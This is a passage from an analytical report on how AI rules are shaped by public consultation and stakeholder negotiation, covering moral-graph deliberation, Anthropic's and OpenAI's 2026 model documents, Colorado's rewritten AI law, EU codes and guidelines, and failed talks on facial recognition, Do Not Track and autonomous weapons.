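A large vote without discussion costs less per person than an assembly and, like a Delphi survey, lets people disagree without having to face anyone more confident. It suits a company that wants to find out where people disagree, as long as somebody then investigates why.

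### Keeping disagreement on the record

Other methods preserve more of the disagreement. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents one called the moral graph, developed with funding from OpenAI. A chatbot first asks each person how an AI should respond to a particular request, such as one for advice about abortion, and what they would pay attention to when making such a choice. It writes this up as a value. Other participants then consider pairs of values and say whether someone who moved from the first to the second would have become wiser. Each judgement becomes an arrow on the graph, labelled with the situation it applies to.

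Suppose one participant wants the chatbot to remind a religious teenager of her faith's teaching on abortion, and another wants it to help her talk to someone she trusts. If most people think moving from the first value to the second is a gain in wisdom, the arrow on the graph points to the second. The first stays there and may be judged wiser in another situation. If people are evenly split, there is no clear arrow, and anyone can see the question is open.

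In a trial with 500 Americans on three requests chosen to be divisive, 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not judged their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest without being given extra weight. But the method assumes that people can agree on what counts as becoming wiser. Someone who believes religious teaching is the highest authority on abortion may see every arrow away from it as a mistake. The chatbot that interviews people and writes up their values may also steer them without their noticing.

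A company can also consult communities whose views would be outnumbered in a national sample. For *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind held discussions about chatbots' answers with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. They consulted each group separately so that its concerns were not lost in an average, and participants could explain what a ranking would have left out. Small groups cannot speak for everyone in a community, though, and a company still has to decide what to do when two communities want opposite things.

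OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values, instead of a single rule. This works best where a choice mainly affects the person making it, such as how blunt a chatbot should be. It does not help with campaign messages, because the voters who receive them have not chosen the sender's settings.

### Outsiders in the 2026 documents

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that explains the company's reasoning. In its acknowledgements, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits dozens of employees, several Claude models that commented on drafts and supplied some of the first text, and 16 named outsiders who gave detailed feedback or took part in discussions. The outsiders include law professor Jonathan Zittrain, Catholic bishop Paul Tighe, and Daniel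 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has warned that AI companies are heading for disaster.

Some of these people disagree with Anthropic about important things. They could comment, but the company decided whom to credit and what to do with their comments. The acknowledgements do not record what anyone objected to or whether an objection changed the text. They also mention no public vote, although three of the credited employees (Esin Durmus, Deep Ganguli and Alex Tamkin) had worked on the 2023 exercise.

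Anthropic writes in the constitution that it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree with the document after reflection, and that it hopes to develop more formal ways of finding out. But the company trained Claude, so Claude's agreement cannot replace that of an independent critic.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company says that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. In March 2026 OpenAI said that feedback forms, published criticism and exercises such as the one in 2025 had led to many changes since the first version. But its staff approve the final text, and it is unclear whether any outside objection altered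 the October version.

Most outside criticism of both documents came after publication. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues urged Anthropic to tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. This is a useful objection to the quality of the rules, and a critic could have made it before publication. After publication, the company's text stands by default, and critics can only hope to influence the next edition.

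### Who keeps the last word

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purpose, design and outcomes of deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. All three matter because a sponsor can control the result at any of these stages, whatever the participants say.

| Decision | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | US adults who had followed news about AI | People in 19 countries who could read English |
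| What they judged | 21 starting statements and participants' own | Prompts and answers that OpenAI had prepared |
| Who interpreted the results | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | OpenAI's researchers and models |
| What the result decided | The training of one experimental model | Nothing until OpenAI's staff approved it |

Anthropic gave up more control than OpenAI did, but over a model it never intended to sell, while OpenAI was considering changes to rules for models that hundreds of millions of people use. Perhaps a company will accept a binding public vote only when little depends on the result.

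The companies have serious reasons for keeping the final decision. OpenAI's reviewers considered, for example, whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended, which participants could not judge from a few sample answers. OpenAI is also less willing to change its most basic safety rules, which protect people outside the sample. If a chatbot helps someone commit a serious crime, the victims will reasonably blame the company, not the participants. Anthropic also doubted that its researchers could have trained the public's model without close help from the method's inventors, so an outside group could hardly have done it alone.

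Self-interest is another possible reason. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) notes that large technology companies funded many of the projects meant to show that AI can help democracy. Such projects may make a company look accountable at little cost. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* finds very little follow-through on calls for public control of AI, even after OpenAI's 2023 grants to ten outside teams. OpenAI had described the grant programme as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute, according to Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes*.

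Even so, commercial interest does not explain every refusal. OpenAI was stricter than the public it had consulted when it rejected looser rules on political content, although they would probably have brought it more business from campaigns. A sponsor may veto a rule because it would harm people or because it would cost the sponsor money, and outsiders can tell which only from the reasons the sponsor publishes.

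A company that may be liable for harm needs to be able to veto a dangerous proposal, but it doesn't also need to choose the prompts and participants or decide how to interpret the responses. Anthropic's exercise shows that a company can share these tasks. The Collective Intelligence Project took no money from the AI developers it worked with, kept editorial control of the consultations and moderated the statements on its own.

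OpenAI could do the same with its next exercise. An outside organisation could pick the prompts, including ones about the rules the company least wants to change, and publish how each group of participants answered. OpenAI could then explain each refusal and put the final wording to the same 1,000 people. It has acknowledged that asking them directly is the only way to learn whether a proposed rule is what they meant.

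## Negotiations among organised interests over AI rules

OpenAI and Anthropic could ignore the answers they got when they consulted the public, but in a stakeholder negotiation some of the parties can block the text or walk away. A working group in Colorado negotiated this way and agreed unanimously on how to rewrite the state's AI law. But United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without a commitment to negotiate a treaty.

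### Negotiated rulemaking in the United States

The best statistics come from American regulations on subjects such as pesticides and drawbridges. Usually a federal agency drafts a regulation, publishes it for comment and issues a final version, which opponents can challenge in court. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first brings together a committee of companies, campaign groups and others with a stake in the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* explains that members make trade-offs among their priorities until they have a draft they can all accept. The agency then publishes a proposal for comment as usual.

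*Reg Neg Redux* (2014) traces the idea of negotiated rulemaking to a 1979 essay by Peter Schuck, and the lawyer Philip Harter later worked out a detailed design. According to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023), every participant had to consent to an agreement unless the group chose a different rule. The agency's negotiator could also tell the others what the agency would probably do if the talks failed.

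Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) checked both promises. By the end of 1996, federal agencies had announced 67 negotiations. They had abandoned 13, not yet finished 19, and produced final rules from 35. Those rules made up only 0.07% of all final rules issued since 1983. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had completed the most, so Coglianese compared its negotiated rules with its ordinary ones.

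| | Negotiated EPA rules | Ordinary EPA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to complete | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Share that ended up in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 26% overall, 35% of major rules |

The time saved is small and may not be real. *Assessing Consensus* calculates that if the EPA had finished its three pending negotiations at the end of 1996, the average would have risen to 1,129 days. The lawsuit figures are also less conclusive than they look, because they cover only 12 rules. If each rule had a 35% chance of ending up in court, there would be about a 21% chance that six or more did. Coglianese's numbers therefore don't establish that negotiation provokes lawsuits, but they do count against the claim that it prevents them.

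Harter replied that Coglianese had used the wrong dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. By his own count, negotiation cut the time by about 32%. He also said that none of the negotiated rules that ended up in court matched what the committee had agreed. If he was right, the lawsuits may have resulted from agencies changing deals after the parties had made them. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese answered that the evidence did not support Harter's criticisms.

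Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, thought both men were measuring the wrong things. They summarised interviews with more than 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations and compared their experiences with those of participants in ordinary rulemaking. The negotiators were more satisfied, said they had learned more and thought their rules were better. Both groups saw the EPA itself and big business as the most influential parties, so negotiation doesn't seem to have made capture worse.

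It did put poorer groups at a disadvantage. No environmental representative reported having all the information they needed, while business representatives reported having it in 70% of their answers. When information was missing, the most common explanation was that somebody had it and hadn't shared it. Competing groups in laboratory experiments also hold back information.

The interviews measured what participants thought of a rule, not how well it worked. They may also have missed some of the least satisfied participants. Coglianese notes that the researchers left out a bitter negotiation over protecting farmworkers from pesticides because they had trouble finding the participants. One party had walked out of those talks, and the final rule took almost seven years. Only six of the 101 people interviewed came from a negotiation that had failed.

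### Colorado's first law and two failed repairs

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in decisions about people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions", such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers, who build the systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination.

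Governor Jared Polis signed the bill reluctantly. Almost immediately, he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised in a letter to revise it, according to KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

Two attempts to revise the law failed in 2025. *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026), in the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's news site The Sum & Substance, gives the fullest account. Rodriguez led a task force but withdrew the resulting bill when few participants backed it. In August, Polis called a special legislative session, where two rival bills failed, mainly over liability.

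One of those bills would have made developers and deployers jointly liable, so that an injured person could recover the full amount from either. Suppose a hiring system unlawfully rejects an applicant, causing $100,000 of harm, and a court finds the developer 30% responsible and the employer 70%. Under joint liability, the applicant could collect the whole sum from the developer, which would then have to pursue the employer for its share. If each company paid only for its own fault, the developer would owe $30,000, and the applicant would lose the other $70,000 if the employer were bankrupt. Lawmakers could not agree on the clause, so they postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026.

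### The governor's working group

In October 2025 Polis chose a working group of representatives from business, technology, labour, consumer groups, hospitals and school districts. It met in private. StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state's 2024 law* quotes Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, as saying that the organisers left legislators out because of the state's open-meeting laws. Privacy may have made it easier for members to offer concessions, but it also keeps outsiders from tracing who gave up what, and tracing concessions is one of the best ways to detect capture.

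The group announced a unanimous framework in March 2026. Titone said many of the yes votes came with caveats. For example, the Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, said it had voted to move the framework forward on the basis of "targeted revisions", according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026).

The resulting bill, Senate Bill 189, passed in less than two weeks in May, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. "Everybody lost and everybody won," Rodriguez said. Brittany Morris Saunders, the head of the Colorado Technology Association, called it "a more balanced path forward". Kjersten Forseth, speaking for a coalition of labour and consumer groups, called it "a good first step". Representative Javier Mabrey voted for the bill because he thought some regulation was better than none, but he wanted people to be able to sue and said the bill did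 "nowhere near enough" to protect them.

The legislature seems to have made the negotiated text slightly stricter. The Sum & Substance reported that the framework gave companies 90 days to fix a violation and did not regulate contracts between developers and deployers. The final law gives companies 60 days and voids contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discrimination to someone else.

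### Old and new duties

The table compares the 2024 law with its replacement, using the text of the old law and lawyers' summaries of the new one, including Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences such a decision |
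| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No separate duty, but existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Risk management | Deployers must run a continuing programme | No requirement |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and after any substantial change | No requirement |
| Discrimination discovered later | Report it to the attorney general within 90 days | No requirement |
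| Notice before a decision | Usually given to the person directly, with a description of the system | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation of a bad outcome | Main reasons, the system's role, and the type and source of the data | The decision and the system's role within 30 days, and more on request |
| Correcting errors | Any incorrect personal data | Factual errors, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
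| Appeal | Human review if technically feasible | Human review if commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can overrule the system |
| Small organisations | Conditional exemption from several duties if under 50 employees | No general exemption for size |
| Time to fix a violation | None guaranteed, though fixing it could help as a defence | 60 days if a fix is possible, until 2030 |
| Private lawsuits under the act | No | No |

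Most of the changes reduce what companies must do, but not all. Arnold & Porter point out that the new definition covers a wider range of technology, because a simple scoring tool can count even if nobody would call it AI. The new law also specifies that a human reviewer must consider the relevant evidence and may not simply defer to the system's output.

### Dilution or repair?

The agreement imposes new duties on some users of AI. Under the new law, a landlord that now screens tenants with software without telling them will have to disclose this, explain rejections and arrange reviews. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that lawmakers moved the law's focus from the technology to its effects on people.

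But the deleted duties were the ones most likely to reveal discrimination that individuals cannot see from their own cases. Suppose a hiring system accepts 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 200 of 1,000 equally qualified women. Each rejected woman could receive an accurate explanation of her own result and still not know about the gap, which appears only when someone compares the totals. The 2024 law required deployers to check for such gaps every year, while the new law leaves this to anyone who suspects discrimination and can obtain the data.

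Some of the old law was probably unworkable. Companies and schools feared that unlimited appeals would take up most of their staff's time, and even the law's sponsor promised changes. But the law never took effect, so there is no data on how many people would have appealed or what an impact assessment would have cost. The new wording on appeals and liability seems to fix problems in the law, but dropping impact assessments altogether, instead of limiting them to large companies or the riskiest systems, seems more likely to weaken it.

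Citizens who deliberated about similar provisions wanted more human control than Colorado's new law provides. Snohomish County's assembly asked for disclosure, but also for humans to make all final decisions and for a board to oversee the county's systems. Its members were making rules for their own local government, though, and might have asked less of a small business. In the month Polis's negotiators began work, 52 Coloradans discussed provisions of the 2024 law in Stanford's poll, and the negotiators could have consulted them.

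### How the deadline changed the fallback

In 2025, businesses negotiating over the 2024 law had good reason to doubt that it would take effect in February 2026 if the talks failed. Lawmakers could postpone it, and they did, so a company that disliked the law could get another delay without agreeing to anything.

By early 2026 agreement had become more attractive to both sides because each side's fallback had got worse, much as the five-party model predicts. Lawmakers could have delayed the law again, but they had already done so once, and companies had to consider that it might take effect in June. Consumer groups had less reason to count on the law surviving after a federal executive order in December 2025 criticised state laws on algorithmic discrimination.

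In April, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department later intervened. Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, and the court ordered the suspension. The lawsuit came too late to explain the group's March agreement, but it may help explain why the bill then passed so quickly. The private group also had different members from the 2025 task force, so the change in fallback may not have been the only reason the group succeeded.

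The dispute continues. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) says the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027. But the court's order covers replacement legislation and protects companies until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in October. The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy statement under which federal law might override even the new version.

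Lobbying has continued over the attorney general's detailed rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies have at least 12 months to comply after the rules are final. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". At the same stage, EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The Colorado Chamber sat in the working group, but the US Chamber did not. A unanimous agreement binds at most the participants, so their allies can still ask for more.

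### The softened red lines of an EU expert group

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them for ethics guidelines. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning specialist at the retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They proposed ruling out autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens, among other uses.

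Metzinger wrote in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019) that the group's chair, former Nokia president Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then asked whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable". He wrote that industry representatives and some other members next insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" altogether. The guidelines published in April 2019 listed "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger counted only four ethicists among the 52 members, while close to half came from companies or business associations.

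This process shows several signs of capture. The Commission chose the members, many of them came from the industry, and the group weakened a prohibition to a concern. However, the evidence is one participant's account of private discussions, and Bergmann's role shows that the industry members did not all want the same thing. Metzinger himself thought the compromise was the best document of its kind in the world.

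Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work for the Commission, presented the guidelines in a 2019 article as one step in a longer process of governing AI. They were voluntary, so a red line in them would not have stopped anyone. Later events also partly support her defence. Two months after the guidelines came out, the same group recommended that governments ban the mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits harmful social scoring. The act does not ban autonomous weapons, because it excludes military systems.

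The European Commission's expert group on AI aimed for consensus, but companies would have faced no new duty if its members had failed to agree. The Commission could then have written its own guidelines or published none. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, could embarrass it publicly, but he had nothing to offer in exchange for concessions.

### The EU code of practice

The parties negotiating the 2025 code on general-purpose AI had a much firmer fallback. The AI Act would impose duties on the makers of these models from August 2025, whether or not anyone agreed on a code. A company that refused to sign would have to prove that it was complying in some other way. The Commission could write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready.

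About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on published drafts of the code. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text. No participant had a veto, so the process was more like a consultation than a negotiation among equals. Companies still had leverage because a code that nobody signed would have been embarrassing.

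Companies had better access. *Coded for privileged access* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, found that model makers had their own workshops with the chairs. Other participants mostly relied on written comments and large online meetings. Meeting the companies separately made sense because they knew how they tested their models. But if they made claims there that civil society groups didn't hear, those groups couldn't respond.

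The drafts changed in both directions on the way to the final text:

- **Discrimination.** Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that makers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft made this optional. The final code names four risks that every signatory must assess, none of them discrimination, but also requires signatories to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.
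- **Outside evaluation.** The final code requires independent evaluators to test the most capable models. A company can avoid this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

The drafters seem to have made a concession on discrimination and then partly reversed it. The exception for similar models may be sensible, because evaluators are scarce and testing nearly identical models twice wastes their time. The exception's effect depends on how strictly the Commission interprets "similar".

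More than two dozen companies signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. This is some evidence against capture, since Meta would have had little reason to object to a code that placed no burden on companies. But several signatories already had safety frameworks similar to what the code required, so the burden on them was probably lighter than it would have been on a newcomer.

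The chairs missed their May deadline and published the code on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began. Delaying the code gained the companies little if the duties still began on schedule, so some businesses lobbied to postpone the duties themselves. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act's main duties. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which are separate from the duties on general-purpose models.

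### Facial recognition without the consumer groups

In February 2014 an agency of the US Department of Commerce began talks on a voluntary privacy code for the commercial use of facial recognition. Anyone could attend, and the participants were supposed to reach a consensus, with no fixed voting rule. If they failed, companies in most states could keep using the technology as before.

After 16 months, the privacy advocates raised a deliberately easy case by asking whether a company should need consent before using facial recognition to identify a stranger by name on a public street. No company or trade association present would agree that it should. In June 2015 nine organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, left the negotiations together.

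After the advocates left, the remaining participants continued the talks and finished a set of recommendations in June 2016. These encouraged companies to tell people about facial recognition and to think about how they used it, but did not require consent. The talks had therefore gone from deadlock to weakened recommendations. The advocates could withhold their approval, but they couldn't impose serious consequences on the others for proceeding without it.

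Illinois had a stronger rule. Its 2008 law on biometric data, such as face scans and fingerprints, requires written consent and allows people to sue. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a case under that law over its photo-tagging system. If a similar law had been the fallback in the national talks, companies would have had a reason to bargain over consent.

### Do Not Track

The dispute over Do Not Track was about online advertising, not AI, but it shows what can happen when a standards body needs the cooperation of the companies it wants to restrain. Do Not Track was a signal that a web browser could send to ask sites not to track the user across the web. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, formed a group to define the signal and how companies should respond to it.

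The signal was technically simple, since the browser only had to send a single character, but advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates disagreed about what "tracking" meant and which uses of data should remain acceptable. Then in 2012 Microsoft announced that its new browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that they shouldn't have to obey a default, because it did not express a user's choice. Their objection was self-interested but not absurd, since the signal was meant to convey what the user wanted.

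Under the consortium's procedures, the chairs could declare a consensus even if some members still objected. But every advertiser had a veto in practice, because adopting the finished standard was voluntary. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who supported strong privacy rules, left the group in July 2013, and the main American alliance of advertising associations left in September. The group closed in January 2019 because too few companies were using what it had produced.

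The group worked in public, with open drafts and mailing lists, but taking part meant following years of calls and messages. An advertising company could pay someone to do that, while most advocates had other work to do. Tracking continued during each additional year of discussion.

Global Privacy Control, a signal that works in almost the same way, has done better in California, where the law requires companies to honour it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that included ignoring the signal.

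### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can find, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. If they don't agree, the existing law of war still applies, and states can keep developing autonomous weapons.

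Consensus among the convention's 128 parties is hard to reach even if nearly all of them are willing. If each were 99% likely to accept a text, independently of the others, the chance of all of them accepting it would be only about 28% (0.99¹²⁸). Real governments influence one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a single determined objector can still stop a treaty.

In November 2026 a review conference in Geneva considered whether to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts among the supporters states that were only open to the idea. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

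*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed in the final days, mostly in private. Løvold favours a treaty, but the changes in wording are clear enough without his commentary.

| Time | Proposed text |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly clarify existing law |
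| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were dropped from the text. An expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and the members will then decide whether it should be binding.

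Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". His view has some merit, because the expert group previously had only to formulate "elements" of an instrument and now has to write one. But the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. Their objection is stronger, because Russia and the United States can use the same veto in 2028.

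Supporters could take the subject to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority and passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 in 2024. They could also write a separate treaty. In the 1990s, governments frustrated with weak rules on landmines left the convention's process and wrote their own treaty, which banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be stricter than anything Russia would accept, but it might not bind the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons.

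### The cases compared

| Case | Decision rule | Fallback | Resources | Openness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negotiated rulemaking | All participants, unless they chose otherwise | The agency writes its own rule | Business had better information | Public notice, then public comment | Satisfied participants, with little clear gain in speed |
| Colorado | Unanimous working group, then a majority of legislators | The 2024 law, another delay or defeat in court | Business, labour and consumer groups all had seats | Private talks, then public votes | Lighter law, with enforcement in doubt |
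| EU expert group | Consensus where possible | Voluntary guidelines by the Commission, or none | Close to half the seats for business | Mostly private drafting, with comments on one draft | Softer guidelines, and some bans later in law |
| EU code of practice | The chairs decide the text, and companies choose whether to sign | The AI Act applies anyway | Model makers had extra access | Published drafts, some private workshops | Code that most leading Western developers signed |
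| Facial recognition | Loose consensus among those present | Companies carry on in most states | Trade associations against non-profits | Open meetings | Walkout, then weak recommendations |
| Do Not Track | The chairs judge consensus, but adoption is voluntary | Tracking continues | Advertisers could afford to wait | Public drafts and mailing lists | Closed without wide adoption |
| Autonomous weapons | Consensus of 128 states | Existing law, and development continues | Military powers need no deal | Private final sessions | No commitment to a treaty |

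In the two AI cases that produced binding duties or a widely signed code, a law had already passed and a deadline was approaching. In the talks on facial recognition, Do Not Track and autonomous weapons, the parties that wanted no rule could prevent one by refusing to agree. Openness doesn't explain the difference, since Colorado's group succeeded after meeting in private and the Do Not Track group failed after working in public.

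These cases can't show how often negotiation fails, because people write far more about walkouts and last-minute vetoes than about dull agreements. Of the 35 negotiated US federal rules that Coglianese counted, the fastest was a little-known rule on when to open drawbridges over the Chicago River, which took 179 days. Negotiators in standards bodies probably settle many minor questions about AI with as little notice, but nobody has counted them.
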